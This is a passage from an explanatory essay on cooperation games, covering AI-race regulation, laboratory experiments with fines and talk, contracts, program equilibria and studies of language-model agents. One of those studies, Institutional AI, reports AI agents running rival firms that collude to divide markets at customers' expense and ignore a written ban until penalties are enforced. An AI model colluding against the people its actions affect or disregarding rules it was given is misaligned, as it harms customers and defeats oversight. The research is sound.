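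The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the Senate about two weeks before the signing (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

Three bills before Congress come closer to what a prisoner's dilemma requires. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator who can block a release doesn't have to work out how large a fine would deter it, because a blocked company can't collect the payoff of 3.

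Fearon's bargaining problem also arises here, because even companies that want a law may disagree about which one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would accept a rule that binds everyone but would prefer one that binds only its rivals. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another of the three bills, and argued that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

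The government may be able to help even in a stag hunt. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so a law might help just by permitting them to agree.

An American law would not end the race with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate, partly because pausing would show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. The initial pause could help bring about an agreement if China is in a stag hunt, and the fallback is meant to keep the United States from losing if China is in a prisoner's dilemma.

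### The cost of each mistake

A convention fails where cheating pays. If both companies in the prisoner's dilemma break their pledges, each gets 1 instead of 2.

Enforcement has a price too, even when nobody needs it. Suppose inspections and paperwork cost each company 0.5.

| Payoff to each company | If it is a prisoner's dilemma | If it is a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Rely on pledges** | 1 | 3 |
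| **Enforce** | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Either mistake lowers the payoff by 0.5, so enforcement is the better choice if a prisoner's dilemma is more than 50 per cent likely. For a company that would keep its own pledge even if its rival cheated, the top left figure is 0 and the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If a broken pledge could lead to a disaster with a payoff 10 lower than that of enforcement, the threshold is only about 5 per cent.

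The table overstates how well pledges work in a stag hunt by assuming they always succeed. It also assumes that enforcement always works, but Shengjia Zhao, a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that doing it badly could make things worse. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, enforcement would not be worth having if it lowered each company's payoff by more than 1.

Needless enforcement can also prevent useful work. If one company owns all four agents in the processor pool and scores them on their combined result, they already turn down any job worth less than the 6 the group loses by running it. If the designer adds the fee of 4.5 and counts it against their score, they will turn down any job worth less than 10.5. No agent will then submit a job worth 8, even though it would leave the group 2 better off.

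Outside evaluators are a sensible first step for the developers under either classification, because a stag hunt may need little else and penalties are hard to apply without evaluators. They could also help show which game the companies are in, since a company that keeps racing despite good evidence that all its rivals are holding back is not behaving as it would in a stag hunt.

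## How conventions and binding institutions perform in dilemmas

In theory, a promise to cooperate has no effect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, while a penalty larger than the gain from cheating is enough to solve it. Experiments with people suggest that talk works better than theory predicts and that fines often work less well, so a designer who has identified a prisoner's dilemma may still not know which remedy to choose.

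### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes thought that agreements were only words without a sword to enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by letting some groups talk, others fine one another, and others do both.

In every round, each of a group's eight members divided 25 tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and a shared one. The shared investment paid 23 cents a token, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the whole group had put into it. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the shared investment, or 4.5 each. The experimenters paid out half of the earnings shown on the computer, so each member would then receive $0.83 for the round. But if the other seven put in 4.5 each, the eighth could put in 20 and receive $1.14. The only equilibrium was 8 tokens each, which paid about $0.70.

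The table shows how much of the possible gain from the shared investment the groups captured. At the equilibrium they would have captured 40 per cent.

| | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| **No talk, no fines** | −3% | −3% |
| **Talk between rounds** | 62% | 62% |
| **Fines, no talk** | 39% | No improvement left |
| **One discussion, then fines** | 85% | 69% |
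| **Groups that agreed on their own fines** | 93% | 90% |
| **Groups that could do so but didn't** | 56% | 56% |

The subjects met face to face but made their choices in private, and afterwards they learned only the group's total. They still broke their agreements just 13 per cent of the time, although talking should have made no difference. In a version with 10 tokens each, they broke their agreements 5 per cent of the time and earned nearly the maximum.

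Subjects could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone else between 10 and 80 cents. If they were selfish, this should have changed nothing either, because anyone who imposed a fine bore the whole fee but shared the benefit of deterrence with seven others. Many subjects paid anyway, usually to fine the heaviest investors, though a few seem to have been taking revenge for being fined themselves. They spent so much on fining that the group was no better off.

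The four groups that met to design their own fines did best, breaking their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. Two other groups had the same opportunity but did not take it, and they broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. There were only six groups, and they chose for themselves whether to adopt fines, so it is hard to know whether the fines increased cooperation or whether groups that were already more cooperative were more likely to adopt them.

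### Why people kept their promises

Talk may have helped the subjects work out how much to invest, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they already had tables of the payoffs and ten rounds of practice. They also seem to have disliked breaking a promise. When total investment was higher than agreed, they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting. This sanction cost nobody any tokens, and it often got him to keep to the agreement again.

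Later experiments by Schmitt, Swope and Walker show that people keep agreements more often when they can tell whether someone has cheated. Only six of the eight players could talk. When a computer invested for the other two, choosing at random between 4 and 12 tokens, the six broke their agreements about 15 per cent of the time. When the other two were people who could invest as much as they liked, the six reached agreement only 31 per cent of the time and broke half of the agreements they made, since any of them could blame the outsiders for a high total. When the experimenters held the human outsiders to between 4 and 12 tokens, the six again kept most of their agreements.

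Some informal monitoring therefore supported these promises, much as cooperation in a repeated game depends on each player noticing what the other does. Communication also improved cooperation less when Rocco and Warglien had people exchange messages by computer instead of meeting. AI agents communicate only through messages, and in GovSim, removing the monthly conversation shortened survival by only about a month.

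### When fines help

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, also found that talk raised contributions to a public good more than punishment did. Only talk raised people's earnings after the cost of punishment was subtracted. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result for a shared resource, where peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yields, with or without talk.

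Punishment worked better when a group organised it. In the experiment in *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96 per cent of groups agreed on a way to conserve a shared pool, but only about a third set up penalties for breaking the agreement. Groups with penalties had a median score of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the rest. In the last round of talks, groups that coordinated their penalties reached 429. Here too, the groups chose for themselves whether to set up penalties.

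An outside authority can also set a rule that is too weak to matter. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a similar game with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. They told some groups to spend no more than the ideal amount of time gathering wood, and each person had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in a round. These groups took more from the forest than groups that had no rule but could talk. The researchers concluded that the rule had made people think more about their own interests and less about the group's, but the talking may explain part of the difference.

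When inspections are rare, fines must be large to deter violations. In pasture (a), where a herder gains 2.5 by adding an animal, the fine would have to exceed 40 if the chance of detection were 1 in 16.

Casari and Plott found that fines can work even when players cannot communicate. For centuries, villages in the Italian Alps let anyone report a neighbour who overused the common land and gave the informer a share of the fine. In the laboratory version, a player could pay to inspect another and keep any resulting fine. With strong fines, groups captured 94 per cent of the possible gain, or 77 per cent after inspection costs, compared with 28 per cent when they had neither fines nor communication. Inspectors made money by catching overusers, so nobody had to enforce the rules at a loss.

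### A contract on the standard payoffs

In laboratory experiments with fines, players decide whether to punish, but a contract can settle that in advance. For example, two people facing the standard prisoner's dilemma could agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 1.5.

| With the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

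A lone defector still collects 3 but pays the other player 1.5, which leaves both with 1.5. If both defect, the two payments cancel out. Each player now does 0.5 better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. So would a fine of that size paid to a court, though the victim would then get nothing.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They proved that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats is best for the group as a whole. The proof covers games that unfold over time, provided everyone can see the full state of play. They also trained agents in several social dilemmas. Learning to use contracts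 raised practical problems, so they designed a training method that led to high total payoffs.

However, the best outcome for the group may not be divided fairly. Alice could offer Bob a contract with the same penalty plus a fee of 0.9 that he owes her for signing, whatever either of them does afterwards. Both would still do best to cooperate, so she would get 2.9 and he would get 1.1. If the only alternative is mutual defection, Bob is better off signing. But he would prefer a contract in which she pays him the fee, and if each holds out for their own version, they can end up with no contract and 1 each. The penalty removes the temptation to cheat, but they still face the bargaining problem that Fearon found in treaties.

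The procedure for signing matters too. If Alice makes an offer and Bob has the last word, he will accept anything that gives him more than 1. If both must sign at the same moment and each expects the other to refuse, neither loses by refusing, so they can remain stuck without a contract they would both prefer.

### Mediators and programs that recognise their copies

Some binding devices need no payments. For example, a mediator can offer to play for anyone who delegates the decision to it, and publish the rule it will follow. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player.

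The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another device in 2004. Each player writes a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's text. Alice submits a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, both cooperate and get 2. If he submits any other program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. When both submit Alice's program, neither player has a reason to switch, even though the game is played only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

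The payoffs are the same for both devices.

| | Other uses the device | Other simply defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the device** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Simply defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A player who uses the device never does worse than one who defects. This makes the device safer than a trigger strategy in a repeated game, where a player gets 0 in the first round if his partner defects. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by using the device alone.

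Copy-checking programs create their own coordination problem. If two companies both want to cooperate but one puts an extra space in its program, the texts differ and both programs defect. The companies first have to agree on the exact text, much as drivers have to agree on a side of the road. They may also disagree about what the programs should do. Alice could write a program that cooperates two-thirds of the time, but only if Bob submits a particular program that always cooperates with hers. If he submits it, she averages 2⅓ and he averages 1⅓, the same unequal outcome that the folk theorem allows in a repeated game.

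Both devices also require commitment. If Bob could read Alice's program and then replace his own before it ran, he would defect and get 3. Someone has to make sure that the programs the players see are the ones that determine their moves.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken them, but most were recent when the study appeared.

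The models played four games: a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, a three-player public goods game, a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other, and a game in which one player has to trust the other to share the returns on an investment. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. With repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see one another's recent record. With mediators and contracts, each player proposed one, the group voted, and everyone then played under the winning proposal.

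The table's figures are averages over the four games, on a scale where mutual defection is 0 per cent and full cooperation is 100 per cent. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including the records of past partners** | 23% | Not calculated |
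| **Reputation, partner's own record only** | 32% | Not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and it became less common as more selfish models spread. These results support the theory better than the experiments with people do. But Tewolde and colleagues did not test talk alone, so their results don't show whether these models would have kept a promise.

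Contracts and mediators worked best, as expected of binding devices. But repetition, which needs no outside enforcement, did almost as well once the less successful models made up a smaller share of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, with an 80 per cent chance of another round, a trigger strategy is worth trying if the other player is more than 25 per cent likely to use one too. Here the payoffs favoured cooperation, and the main obstacle was that some players were erratic. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that one action was best but chose at random anyway to stay unpredictable.

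Tewolde and colleagues proved that each kind of mechanism can support full cooperation among rational players, yet reputation achieved less than half as much as contracts. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so a good reputation was worth little. Adding information about a partner's past partners made the results worse, although in theory it helps players distinguish justified punishment from betrayal. Cooperation was also higher when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what incentives would suggest. The models seem to have had trouble using records of other players' behavior, which a better penalty would not fix.

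The proof also rules out none of the bad equilibria. Under all of these mechanisms, everyone can still defect throughout and reject any contract on offer. A group has to settle on good terms, and the models differed in how well they did this. Under contracts, the Gemini model without reasoning earned 114 per cent of what it would have earned under full cooperation, because other players' payments added to its score. Claude, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56 per cent.

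Tewolde and colleagues also tried a stag hunt, where a convention should be enough. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to settle on hunting stag. The mechanisms solved this, except that contracts did not help GPT-4o or the Qwen model. Contracts were the most powerful remedy for the dilemma, but they may have been too complicated to help weaker models coordinate.

### Norms that agents make for themselves

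The agents in those experiments knew the payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information to see whether norms could develop from experience. Their agents share a renewable resource and have to eat a fixed amount each round. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves. Nobody tells the agents how their harvest affects the stock or their later income, but they see their own results and those of a few others.

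After harvesting, an agent can pay to punish another. Each agent then proposes a norm in a short sentence, the group votes, and everyone receives the winning norm before the next round. This procedure replaces the discussions in GovSim and takes less computation, since each agent needs only two calls to the model, one to propose and one to vote. No software checks whether anyone obeys the norm, so the agents judge for themselves who deserves punishment.

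Gupta and colleagues first checked their design with ten simple rule-following agents that copied richer neighbours. Cooperation lasted while the agents could punish and faded after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. They then put language models in rich and scarce environments, with altruistic or selfish starting strategies. Punishment and social learning could produce cooperation in different models, but some consistently sustained it better than others.

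Copying successful neighbours is a risky way to learn in a dilemma, as pasture (a) shows. All four herders bear the same damage, so anyone who adds an animal ends up 4 ahead of anyone who doesn't. A herder who calculates will hold back if the expected penalty is above 2.5, his own gain from adding an animal, but one who copies whoever is richest will hold back only if it is above 4. Punishing also leaves the punisher poorer than a neighbour who leaves it to others, so imitation tends to weaken the punishment that sustains the norm.

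In this design, the vote serves as a convention and the punishment as a sanction. Cooperation did not last without the sanction, at least for the simple agents.

### A written ban and an enforced one

The team that studied the energy reserve has also compared an unenforced rule with the same kind of rule backed by penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents run competing firms. In each round, the firms decided how much of several goods to sell, and the price of a good fell as its total supply rose. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the markets, with each specialising in different goods. The researchers wanted to stop this cooperation because it came at the expense of customers.

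The firms operated under three arrangements. In the first, they had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a public document listed the penalties for collusion and how a firm could return to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another imposed the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the firms' decisions directly, so any effect had to come from the incentives and what the firms knew about them.

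The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, spread over six pairings of models, of which three matched a model with itself and three matched different models. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of those with enforcement, and average severity on the researchers' scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban brought no reliable improvement.

This is good evidence that penalties can restrain agents when instructions don't. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because these firms were better off if they both ignored the ban, whereas people who pledge not to overgraze a shared pasture all want the pledge to be kept.

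Breaking up a cartel may also take a smaller penalty than enforcing an agreement, because firms in a cartel are already tempted to defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with *d* at 0.75, two colluding firms each get 2 a round, and a firm that defects averages 1.5. A fine of just over 0.5 for each round of collusion makes defecting the better choice. In the one-off dilemma, deterring defection takes a fine above 1.

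### Treaties that coordinate

The firms faced a regulator with power over them, but states have no higher authority to fine them. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), the economist Scott Barrett writes that treaties often implore states to act for the common good, and some try to punish free riders. A few coordinate what states do, and Barrett wants more of these.

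In slides from the same year, Barrett complains that negotiators have repeatedly treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma and then relied on voluntary contributions. He says the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination, so it should focus on coordination. He also cites an experiment on "pledge and review", in which players set a target, pledged contributions and commented on one another's plans. The reviews raised the targets, which in turn raised the pledges, but they did not raise contributions.

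His favourite example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He calls it the best climate agreement so far, since many of those chemicals also warm the planet. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the treaty's success to a threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The article also describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a group of countries that would cut emissions and give one another trade benefits unavailable to outsiders.

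To see how such a threat works, suppose the herders of pasture (a) also trade with one another, and any two who stop trading each lose 3. Some of them form a pact whose members add no animals and refuse to trade with anyone outside it.

| Other herders in the pact | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He joins and restrains** | −13.5 | −9 | −4.5 | 0 |
| **He stays out and adds an animal** | −2 | −3.5 | −5 | −6.5 |

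A herder now does best to join if at least two others have joined, and to stay out otherwise. There are two equilibria, one where all four herders join and one where they all stay out, and all of them prefer the first. The threat has turned their dilemma into a problem like the stag hunt, as Bruns says enforceable sanctions can do. Each herder still needs assurance that the others will join, which is the problem Bruns warns about. If the others decide independently, a herder should join only when he thinks each of them is more than 64 per cent likely to join.

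A treaty can remove that fear by taking effect only once all four herders have signed. A herder who signs then loses nothing if another refuses, and if all sign, they end up with 0 instead of −2. But any one of them can block the treaty, which becomes a serious problem with 190 countries.

Trade threats do not always turn a dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game "at best". In the pasture, if each broken trading link cost 0.5 instead of 3, a herder facing three members would lose 1.5 in trade by staying out and still gain 2.5 from his animal, so he would stay out and the dilemma would remain.

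Barrett's classification is close to Stein's, but where Stein would choose a remedy to fit the game, Barrett changes the game to fit what the international system can do. He still sees a temptation to cheat on climate change. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, an assessment of the Paris Agreement, he calls enforcement the biggest challenge, both because countries are tempted to free ride and because each may be unwilling to cut emissions without an assurance that others will. In the terms used earlier, the first motive is greed and the second is fear, and a trade restriction has to remove the greed before coordination can deal with the fear.

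### Who enforces the enforcement

In nearly all of these experiments, a computer deducted the fines or carried out the contract. Outside the laboratory, someone has to choose to enforce them, and doing so often leaves that person worse off.

Countries could, for instance, promise to match one another's emissions cuts, which would make each country's cuts more worthwhile. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* notes that if countries can go back on these promises, the promises are only cheap talk and the original dilemma returns. The article answers that international law treats treaties as binding. But that principle is a custom among states, and no world police force enforces it. States have reason to respect it partly because they want other states to respect it too.

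The herders' pact has the same difficulty. If one herder leaves and adds an animal, each of the other three loses 1.5 from the damage and another 3 if he stops trading with the leaver. Each would rather let the other two punish. If all three reason this way, nobody punishes, so the threat that held the pact together isn't credible.

The members could agree to refuse trade with anyone who goes on trading with the leaver. A member who expects the other two to enforce this agreement loses 3 by punishing and 6 by not punishing, so he punishes. If he expects neither of them to enforce it, he loses 3 by punishing and nothing by not punishing, so he goes on trading. The pact can therefore deter cheating only while its members expect one another to enforce it, so its sanctions depend on a convention.
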